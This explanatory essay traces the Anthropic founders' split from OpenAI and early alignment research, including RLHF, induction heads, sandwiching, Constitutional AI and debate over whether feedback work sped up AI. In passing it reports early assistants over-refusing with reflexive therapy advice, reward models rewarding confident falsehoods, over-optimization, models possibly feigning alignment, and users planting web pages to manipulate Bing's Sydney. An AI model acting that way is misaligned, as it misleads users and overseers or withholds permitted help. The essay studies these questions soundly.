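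Hilton's figures are good evidence about who continued OpenAI's research on human feedback, but poor evidence about how many safety-minded people left. The critics are surely right that OpenAI lost more than one team's headcount shows. However, they had no figures for the wider group, and the claim about the engineers is hearsay.

The count is also out of date. By 2026 Jeff Wu and Daniel Ziegler, who co-wrote the summarization paper, had worked on an interpretability tool for Anthropic's models, and Leike had joined the company. So part of OpenAI's alignment team did end up working with Anthropic, but later than people usually think.

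### Accounts of why they left

The accounts give four main reasons for the split: disagreement about the dangers of AI, OpenAI's move into products, distrust of its chief executive Sam Altman, and a struggle over who controlled research. Most of the accounts date from years later, when OpenAI and Anthropic were rivals.

Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, draws on her own reporting. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Some sworn testimony about Altman also became public in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, including testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Khaleej Times reported her testimony in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

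| Account | Date | Kind of evidence | What it emphasizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email to the board | November 2019 | Written at the time, known through Hagey and Jin | Amodei's rank and public recognition |
| Amodei's last memo | Late 2020 | Written at the time, known through Hagey and Jin | Public benefit over products |
| Announcement by OpenAI | December 2020 | Written at the time, first-hand | Research over products |
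| The Amodeis' interview with the Future of Life Institute | March 2022 | Retrospective, first-hand | Commitment to one research plan |
| Hao's *Gods and Demons* | 2025 | Retrospective, reported | Catastrophic risk and distrust of Altman |
| Article by Hagey and Jin | 2026 | Retrospective, reported | Safety, power, credit and personal grievances |
| Murati's testimony, in Khaleej Times | May 2026 | Retrospective, first-hand, sworn | Altman's conduct toward executives |

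### Disagreement about danger

Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that Amodei and his cofounders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. Anthropic later built its reputation on this difference.

Hagey and Jin trace a related disagreement to early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. He shared a house in San Francisco with his sister and Karnofsky, and Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, used to visit. Brockman argued that the people building AI should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky were wary of announcing their boldest predictions publicly, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this conversation as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

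The next dispute came in the fall of 2017. An adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with each other, and eventually with the US government. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting, but he stayed for another three years.

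Some evidence suggests that safety was not the whole explanation. Amodei and Altman agreed on the largest research decision of the period, which was to scale up language models quickly. According to Hao's book, Altman also accepted Amodei's argument for not releasing them immediately. Hagey and Jin say that the founders left over concerns about safety, but they don't describe any safety measure that Amodei proposed in 2020 and Altman refused.

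Anthropic's founders were restrained at first. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that the risk of losing control of powerful AI was part of his group's motivation, but that he was unsure how useful it was to talk about it a lot. When he and his sister explained why they had started the company, neither accused OpenAI of neglecting safety.

Hilton's post conflicts more directly with Hao's account. In 2022 he thought OpenAI's leaders understood and accepted the basic case for worrying about existential risk. In his view, they differed from many alignment researchers on questions of fact, because they expected AI to improve more gradually, were more hopeful about solving alignment by experiment, and worried more about malicious uses of AI. However, Altman and Murati had read his draft, and in March 2026 Hilton wrote that he no longer held many of the opinions in the post.

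### Products

The evidence from 2020 points most clearly to product development as a reason for the departures. OpenAI said that Amodei's new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The same announcement gave Murati a larger job as senior vice president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called safety a key part of her role. OpenAI was therefore bringing research and safety closer to its products just as its head of research left for a project expected to do less product work.

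Amodei's last memo at OpenAI suggests that he cared about the balance between commercial and public-good work. Hagey and Jin report that in it he divided AI companies into "market companies" and "public-good companies". A market company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and addresses the other dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei thought that OpenAI was a market company and that the best mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

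So he did not object to all commercial work. Similarly, the complaint about Microsoft in Hao's chapter is that Altman was not open about the company's deal with OpenAI. Amodei's team had benefited from the deal itself, training GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft supplied. One person also passed on rumors that the founders disliked how OpenAI had handled the GPT-3 release, but called them hearsay.

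In OpenAI's announcement, Altman said he looked forward to working with the new company, and Dario Amodei thanked him and told colleagues they shared the goal of safe AGI. These statements may not reflect everything the two sides thought. Daniela Amodei had been negotiating the group's exit through lawyers, so both companies had reason to choose their words carefully. A reader in December 2020 could not have guessed from the announcement that relations between OpenAI's executives had been bad for years.

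### Trust in Altman

According to Hagey and Jin, the distrust began after a round of layoffs in 2017. Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, for a spreadsheet listing every employee's contributions. Between 10 and 20 percent of the staff of 60 lost their jobs, including one future founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the process was needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised this, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

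Brockman and Sutskever could have had the power to remove Altman without running the company, so the two promises do not strictly contradict each other. But someone who had made it a condition that the two men not be in charge would reasonably have wanted to know about the other promise.

In early 2020, by the same account, Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. He said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

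*Gods and Demons* describes the same complaint in general terms. Amodei thought that Altman won people's agreement by telling them what they wanted to hear, and that they realized too late that he had misled them. Such complaints about chief executives are common, but Amodei believed that Altman's behavior could endanger humanity because he might be the one in charge of AGI. His distrust of Altman was therefore partly a worry about safety, and it is hard to say which of the two made him leave.

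Murati's testimony gives this complaint some independent support. She said she was concerned about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", and that he was at times deceptive with her and others. She had no obvious reason to take Amodei's side, since the split brought her a promotion and she remained at OpenAI for years. According to Fortune (2025), Sutskever said in 2023 that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". He too had no obvious reason to side with Amodei, who had tried to keep him from running OpenAI.

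But testimony about how Altman treated Murati does not establish why other people left in 2020. Musk's lawyers also used such statements to attack Altman's credibility, Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

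Amodei has been much harsher about Altman since the two companies became rivals. In early 2026, during a dispute over military uses of AI, he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to Anthropic's staff and said he had often seen such behavior from Altman. Hagey and Jin note that Anthropic presents itself as the "healthy alternative" to its competitors, which gives Amodei a commercial reason to say the split was over principles.

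### Control of research

The most specific stories in Hagey and Jin are about who would run OpenAI's research, especially its language work. After Alec Radford's early GPT research, Brockman wanted to join the project. Daniela Amodei, who led it with Radford, refused and offered to step down rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei listed reasons to keep Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified to be drawn into a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

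They also fought over credit. In 2018 Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama and had not told him. He found out only because Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide. He also resented hearing Brockman discuss OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because he thought he had contributed more to it than Brockman had.

In 2019 Amodei asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and emailed the board in November that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman wrote that Amodei had agreed in return to stop disparaging colleagues' projects he didn't believe in. If Hagey and Jin report the email correctly, it is strong evidence that executives were already fighting over research a year before the split, although it gives only Altman's version of the agreement.

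By March 2020, relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to review each other in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her way. He had shown Altman the review first, and Altman had called it "tough but fair". She answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

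Late that year Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. His reported terms were about authority and colleagues, and did not include a limit on products or a larger budget for safety research. He could have expected to get those himself, however, if he answered only to the board.

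The founders also stress control in their own account, but they leave out the quarrels. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling and safety together, inside a larger organization that was also doing other things. They decided they would prefer an organization that could make all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind. He did not say who or what at OpenAI had stood in the way. Hagey and Jin's sources blame particular people, while the Amodeis described a difference in research strategy, and both accounts could be true.

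Under the plan in Anthropic's registration statement, a company whose only initial members are Anthropic's seven founders would hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. The founders would not control the board, however, because a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect most of its directors.

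## What Anthropic's first research took from OpenAI

Anthropic published its first paper in December 2021, about a year after its founders left OpenAI for disputed reasons. By the end of 2022 it had published work on training assistants, interpretability, testing models for harmful behavior, and using models to supervise other models.

At least 12 of the first paper's 22 authors had worked at OpenAI. The same 12 co-wrote Anthropic's first interpretability paper and its first paper on human feedback. Earlier papers and staff records show what 11 of them had done at OpenAI.

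| Earlier work at OpenAI | Authors of Anthropic's first paper who took part |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann, McCandlish |
| Scaling laws | Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish |
| Codex, a model that writes computer code | Amodei, Joseph, Kaplan, McCandlish |
| Policy | Askell, Clark, Hernandez |
| Learning from human feedback | Amodei, Brown |
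| Debate and amplification | Amodei, Askell |
| Interpretability | Olah |

Most of the group had built large language models. Only Amodei and Amanda Askell had published on debate or amplification, and nobody from the Reflection team had joined yet. But Anthropic's author lists include people who mainly ran computing systems or gave advice, so the lists are better evidence of who worked there than of who did the research. According to the first paper's contribution list, Jared Kaplan conceived and led the project, and Amodei, Chris Olah and Jack Clark advised.

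### Helpful, honest and harmless

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant tries to do what the user asks and requests more details when it needs them. An honest one gives accurate information and conveys how sure it is, and it is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb.

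These aims can conflict, because an assistant can't help a would-be bomber without harming others. Paul Christiano's definition of alignment covers only trying to do what users want, so an assistant that willingly helped the bomber could still count as aligned.

The researchers began with the simplest method they could think of. They wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's question. The model continued in the same style, answering as the assistant would. They tried this prompt on seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion weights.

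| Measure | How it changed with model size |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers, on about 200 pairs the researchers wrote | Larger models did better, and the prompt increased their advantage |
| Writing computer code | The prompt made small models worse and the two largest better |
| Toxic language | It increased with size without the prompt and seemed to decrease with it |
| Ratings by people who chatted with the prompted models | They rose steadily up to 13 billion weights, then hardly changed |

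None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the larger models also improved on the questions about harm. Askell and colleagues suspected that the ratings leveled off because the raters were in a hurry, not because the two largest models were equally good.

A long prompt takes up space in the context window that the user's text could fill. The team therefore trained a copy of the model to predict without the prompt what the original predicted with it, a method they called context distillation. If C is the prompt and X the text that follows, training minimizes the KL divergence between the original's p(X|C) and the copy's p(X).

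This differs from training on the prompt itself. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Training on that list teaches the model that people sometimes count, but does not make it predict that its next text will start with 64.

The paper also compared training models to rank answers with training them to imitate good ones. Ranking worked much better when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but the two methods did about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. This was a good reason to use human comparisons to train an assistant, since most of what people ask for can be done more or less well.

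### Whether building an assistant was alignment research

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that Anthropic was inventing assistants to have something to make helpful, honest and harmless, rather than making existing assistants safer. He finds it "ironic to the point of absurdity" that the company described building the predecessor of its product Claude as tackling alignment directly. He says he doesn't know which of the paper's authors sincerely believed this.

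In the paper, Askell and colleagues argued that most alignment research dealt with specialized systems or small parts of the problem, or was speculative. They thought this was excusable only while "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available", and researchers now had large language models. People could ask a general assistant anything, so it could fail in many ways that a narrow experiment would miss. They shared the worry that very capable systems would be a different kind of problem, but thought researchers should first try to align the models they had. If researchers kept failing, that would itself be an argument for more caution.

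Ngo is right that "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" mixes alignment with capabilities. The paper acknowledges that its test questions made no effort to separate the two, and that larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. Because being helpful includes being able to do the task, almost any improvement in a model counts partly as progress on alignment. The paper also warns that its comparisons could help people who care only about capabilities.

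But the justification holds even if the assistant is commercially useful. Researchers need an assistant to study how assistants mislead people, and the prompt experiments showed how the effects of a safety method change with model size. The argument is weaker as a reason for Anthropic to build its own assistant, since OpenAI was training models to follow instructions at the same time. That reason depends on whether outsiders could have studied OpenAI's models closely enough, which the paper does not discuss.

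### An induction head, step by step

Anthropic's first interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), appeared the same month. The team wanted to do for language models what the Circuits articles had done for an image classifier. GPT-3 and similar models are transformers, a type of network that works differently from that classifier, so the team had to develop new methods.

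A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of the text. Each layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. Parts called attention heads move information from one position to another. If xⱼ is the list at position j, a head adds this to the list at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ.

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, and W is a table of weights that determines what the head copies. The paper's central idea is to multiply out the network's weights and rewrite the network as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to predictions. Researchers can then study where each head attends (A) separately from what it copies (W).

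A model with only one layer of attention heads mostly learns patterns of three tokens. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", a head may make "mind" more likely to come next. The same head may learn "keep … at bay". But which words it makes more likely depends only on "keep", so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers could explain this mistake by reading the weights.

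A two-layer model can learn a more general rule using what the team called an induction head. The team demonstrated these heads on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Suppose the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once.

1. In the first layer, a head at "ley" looks back one place and records that the previous token was "urs".
2. The text later reaches "D" and "urs" again. In the second layer, the induction head at this new "urs" looks for an earlier position with "urs" on record, and finds "ley".
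3. The head copies "ley" to the current position, which makes "ley" a more likely next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the second step uses the record made in the first. The team tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such text, but the induction heads still found the right positions.

The models in the paper had no ordinary neurons. These hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and the team had made little progress in understanding them. GPT-3 is also much deeper than the paper's models, with 96 layers. Anthropic later found a programming error that had affected one diagram. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that looks at the last several tokens, so the circuit was more complicated than the simple account, though the main mechanism was the same.

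Olah led the project behind "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", discovered induction heads and wrote the first draft. He is the only main contributor to OpenAI's Circuits work among the paper's 25 authors, though he and his coauthors thank Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata. Olah therefore brought interpretability research to Anthropic without most of his old team.

### Human feedback on conversations

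*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) replaced the prompt with the method OpenAI and DeepMind had developed in 2017, including its formula for predicting preferences.

Paid workers chatted with the models and chose between two answers at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the worse one. The team collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, compared with about 65,000 in OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. For about five weeks, the team retrained its models roughly once a week and gave the workers the new versions to judge.

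- Workers preferred the best model's answers to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time. The researchers warned that this might not hold for real tasks.
- The smaller models got worse at a range of standard tests after the training, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights got better on most of them.
- Early versions were too cautious. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

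The model's caution came partly from how the team collected its data. Workers had chosen the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but had no examples of thoughtful refusals to learn from.

Bai and colleagues also looked for over-optimization. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against the first reward model. The two reward models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. For much of the training, reward increased in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI also used the square root of the KL divergence in their formulas for over-optimization later that year.

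Mistakes by the workers who compared answers remained a problem, as they had been at OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. Workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. In one test, the reward model scored a confident, inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections far above an admission of ignorance.

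Ngo says "harmless" in this paper was implicitly about political correctness. The researchers did test for gender bias and toxic language, but their first example of a harmful goal is planning a bank robbery.

### Oversight, a year later

Anthropic's first paper mentions debate and amplification only in passing, as proposals that might depend on accurate models of human preferences. Anthropic published its first experiment on scalable oversight in November 2022.

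*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts grade the results. This lets researchers study how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors while experts can still check the answers.

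This trial used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered 100 difficult exam questions, and 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words with five minutes for each question. With help from an assistant that often made mistakes, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

The sample was very small, with five people per task. The researchers excluded one from each group who had done better unaided than the assistant, which left four. This was reasonable because the design requires participants who do worse than the model on their own. The participants also just chatted with the assistant, with no debate or other special procedure.

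Bowman and colleagues listed debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as methods for later experiments. They wrote that there had been relatively little experimental work on such proposals, and cited two exceptions, OpenAI's papers on summarizing books and on models that criticize summaries. Anthropic thus recognized that OpenAI's remaining team had already tested part of the idea.

A month later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, let a model do the supervising. Their method had three main steps:

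1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and answers it. The researchers then have the model criticize its answer according to a written principle and rewrite it.
2. They train a new model on the rewritten answers.
3. This model produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle. These choices train a reward model, which then trains the assistant.

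The researchers trained the assistant with roughly ten principles and no human labels for harm, though people still judged helpfulness. Workers found it less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels. It also explained its refusals instead of giving evasive answers.

Amplification and debate are meant to improve a person's judgment with a model's help. In Constitutional AI, people write the principles, but a model applies them. Bai and colleagues wrote that this kind of supervision could work for more powerful systems only if the supervising model also grew more capable and stayed aligned. Constitutional AI does not explain how that model could stay aligned, as amplification was meant to.

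### The two labs' output compared

Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* lists the alignment research OpenAI had recently released as of August 2022: self-critiquing models, InstructGPT, WebGPT and book summaries. At the time, one OpenAI team worked on aligning the models the company was selling, and another worked on supervising work beyond human ability. The table also includes Gao, Schulman and Hilton's paper.

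| Line of work | Anthropic, December 2021 to December 2022 | OpenAI's remaining staff, 2021 and 2022 | Continued at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for language models | The helpful and harmless assistant | InstructGPT, WebGPT | Both |
| Effects of model size and over-optimization | Parts of both assistant papers | Formulas for over-optimization | Both |
| Interpretability | Transformer circuits, with follow-ups on induction heads and superposition | Most of it stopped | Anthropic |
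| Models that help people judge | One experiment, November 2022 | Book summaries, criticisms of summaries | Both, at OpenAI first |
| Models that judge in place of people | Constitutional AI | None on Hilton's list | Anthropic |
| Theory of debate and amplification | Named as methods to test | No new theory, though the book project used a form of amplification | Neither |

On one reading, Anthropic took large models, interpretability and direct work on assistants from OpenAI, but not the theory of oversight. The papers from its first months and their author lists fit this reading well. Separate teams had done these kinds of work at OpenAI, whereas the same former OpenAI employees co-wrote all of Anthropic's early papers on them.

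The theory did not continue at OpenAI either, because Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had both left. OpenAI continued its experimental work on helping people judge, and Anthropic started similar work within two years.

On the other reading, the split separated people more than research topics, because both labs were soon doing much the same work with human feedback. InstructGPT came out shortly before Anthropic's April 2022 paper, and DeepMind's Sparrow followed in September. The differences were fairly small. Bai and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had not trained InstructGPT to be harmless, had used reward models of at most 6 billion parameters, and had not kept collecting judgments on new versions of its model. Jan Leike and Jeff Wu of OpenAI commented on a draft of Anthropic's first paper, which also thanks Christiano for helpful discussions. This reading fits the work on human feedback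 but not interpretability, which largely moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

Published papers are an incomplete record of either lab's work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities, methods for training safer models, and tests of whether those methods work. It says that Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research before releasing it.

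In the statement, Anthropic also lists debate among its present and past work, and says that debate and Constitutional AI can work only on large models. So it had not given up on debate, though none of its main papers from 2021 and 2022 tested it. Anthropic was starting to sell Claude when it published the statement, and had a commercial reason to present large models as necessary for safety. But Amodei had made nearly the same argument in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

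Anthropic described interpretability as a "big, risky bet" that might reveal whether a model was only pretending to be aligned. It also defended human feedback work as real safety research, arguing that Constitutional AI and its own research on debate would have been impossible without that work. OpenAI's team had given a similar reason for moving its feedback experiments to language in 2019.

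## Whether the human-feedback work sped up AI capabilities

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all presented their work on human feedback as safety research, and all three used it to build chatbots. Whether the work sped up AI depends on what would have happened if the safety researchers had done something else. Other people might have developed the method a little later, or companies might have managed without it. Estimates therefore rely heavily on guesses about what other people would have done.

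### From summaries to ChatGPT

After the 2020 paper on summaries, Ryan Lowe came to lead the part of Paul Christiano's team that applied human feedback to OpenAI's products, and it grew into a separate team. Its main result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, led by Lowe and Jan Leike. They started with GPT-3 and trained it further in three steps:

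1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 requests, most of which the contractors had written themselves.
2. For another set of 33,000 requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from the pairs.
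3. Reinforcement learning trained the model to score well on the reward model. The researchers kept the KL penalty from the earlier work and mixed in some ordinary next-word training, because without it the model got worse at several standard tests.

When a user asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of following instructions.

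The further training, through imitation and reinforcement learning, took less than 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks their customers wanted done, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

John Schulman and others had meanwhile built WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 that answers questions from Reddit by searching the web, following links and quoting passages as references. Labelers preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56 percent of the time. Ouyang, Wu, Schulman and Hilton worked on both WebGPT and InstructGPT.

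Richard Ngo remembers Schulman justifying WebGPT as alignment research by arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. In a comment under *What just happened?*, another member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls telling the people involved that this was a poor reason.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Christiano thinks Schulman's team built it. Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code and some of InstructGPT's techniques, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the human-feedback training but dropped the unreliable browsing. This account is second-hand, but few people dispute that safety researchers helped develop the methods behind ChatGPT. They disagree about how much those methods contributed to its success and how soon others would have developed them.

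### What feedback added to imitation

Christiano believes that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said it succeeded partly because it was easy to try and talked directly to the public, whereas earlier models mostly served software developers. He also said that few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was.

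Ngo answers with InstructGPT's best-known result, that labelers preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. He adds, citing the paper's first figure, that the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. If the larger model did have that training, the result would count strongly against Christiano.

But Ngo has misread the figure. It does include a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights, and the researchers compared every other model with it. The small InstructGPT outperformed a different model, a GPT-3 with no fine-tuning. That result therefore measures the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning, whereas Christiano's claim is about what reinforcement learning adds to imitation.

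Better evidence comes from comparing models of the same size, one trained only by imitation and the other also trained on human comparisons. All the models in this table have 175 billion weights.

| System | What it used in addition to imitation | How often people preferred it to imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 73% |
| WebGPT | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 58% |
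| WebGPT | The reward model's choice from 64 answers | 68% |

A score of 50 percent would mean no difference. Comparisons clearly helped, so Christiano's description of imitation as working "nearly as well" seems too generous for InstructGPT. It is more accurate for WebGPT, where reinforcement learning added fairly little and the larger gain required generating 64 answers to every question. The models that used comparisons also benefited from more human work. OpenAI's experiment with book summaries partly corrected for this, and a mixture of examples and comparisons still did better.

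Some evidence counts against Beth Barnes's objection that InstructGPT had learned the tastes of its particular labelers. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. However, the second group came from the same two hiring services, and none of the labelers were the customers who had written the requests.

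Two OpenAI models allow a less controlled comparison. According to Christiano, OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and its successor, text-davinci-003, with human feedback. The head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement on similar tasks. A reader objected that average accuracy on standard tests is a poor measure of a model's commercial value, since a large company also has to worry about how its chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something embarrassing.

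Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, is weak evidence about the effect of human feedback. Microsoft released it in early 2023, and it soon became notorious for aggressive replies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Sydney showed that human feedback made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Ngo also cites Sydney, and states as fact that it was not trained with human feedback. But Habryka was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern about Microsoft's methods. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages for it to find, which could not have worked on the original ChatGPT.

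### Whether others would have done it

Christiano doubts that the method depended on him or his team. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would "pretty obviously" have built this or something equally good. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he also argued more generally that safety researchers' accidental contributions should be a small part of total AI progress, because they are a small share of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up.

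Habryka replied that human feedback had removed a commercial bottleneck. Earlier companies had struggled to stop their chatbots from saying controversial things, and he thought human feedback gave much finer control than imitation. He found Schulman a poor example because Schulman was partly motivated by safety. Schulman might have avoided the work, he argued, if convinced that it removed such a bottleneck. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have avoided it, because he thinks Schulman wants to make useful things.

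Habryka also pointed to the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, during which no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own human-feedback system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind's Sparrow is a possible counterexample, but Geoffrey Irving, who had led the early language work at OpenAI, was one of its supervisors.

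Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said he expected Sparrow to fail because using reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy. He now says, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." So at least one leader with plenty of money and staff did not see the method's value in advance, which partly supports Habryka. But Hassabis's doubts did not stop his researchers, and the published papers explained the method to everyone. Once OpenAI had published it, other companies had less reason to develop it independently, so their failure to do so doesn't show that they couldn't have.

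Ngo instead sees the same history as a "colossal coordination failure", because the people most likely to build a chatbot if OpenAI's team held back were also researchers worried about safety, and they too could say that someone else would do it. If every group excuses its work this way, each may be right that its own effect is small, while together they bring the technology forward by years.

### Harder methods and the cost of delay

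Christiano defended the work partly by saying that it made little difference to AI capabilities. He also saw it as a necessary step toward debate and recursive reward modeling, and as a source of realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them.

He conceded one strong objection, that the team could have waited for others to develop human feedback and spent the time on methods better suited to small models, because the harder methods mostly did not work with models of GPT-3's size. He also thought that safety researchers had probably done more harm by helping to train large language models than by working on feedback.

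His other argument applied the idea of an overhang, or unused room for growth, to the usefulness of models as well as to spending on them. He argued that if companies do not train their models to be helpful, people will underestimate the models for longer and then invest more suddenly when they discover the mistake. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

Suppose early chatbots bring dangerous AI forward from 2036 to 2035, but lengthen the last stage, when systems are nearly dangerous, from two years to three. Researchers then have one year less overall, but one year more to work on the systems they can learn the most from. If the last stage still takes two years, they lose a year without gaining any time on those systems.

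The argument therefore depends on a shortage of chips, or something like it, in the last stage, but ChatGPT also helped attract investment in chips. Ngo notes in *What just happened?* that AI investment accounted for 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve itself through better software alone. In that case, a shortage of chips might not slow progress much.

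Readers of the essay disagreed about this last point. One argued that even software progress would be slower if it happened early, when there were fewer chips to run on. Another replied that this progress would probably coincide with the fastest growth in chip investment, so earlier efforts to use up the overhang would be very badly timed. A third, who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now thinks that four more years of improving chips would not have made progress much faster. The argument looks weaker than it did in 2023, though nobody can test it until the last stage arrives.

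### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

In a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. The guess depends on how much of the field's progress one credits to a single person. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten.

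Habryka began with ChatGPT's effect on investment, which he compared to an extra $10 billion for capabilities research. Christiano called this unreasonable, and Habryka then explained how one could reach the figure:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.
2. Investment differs between good and bad years by about 50 percent. Half of this depends on how well products do, which makes $50 billion to $125 billion.
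3. ChatGPT was by far the biggest new AI product in years, so it could plausibly account for 8 to 20 percent of that amount, or $10 billion.

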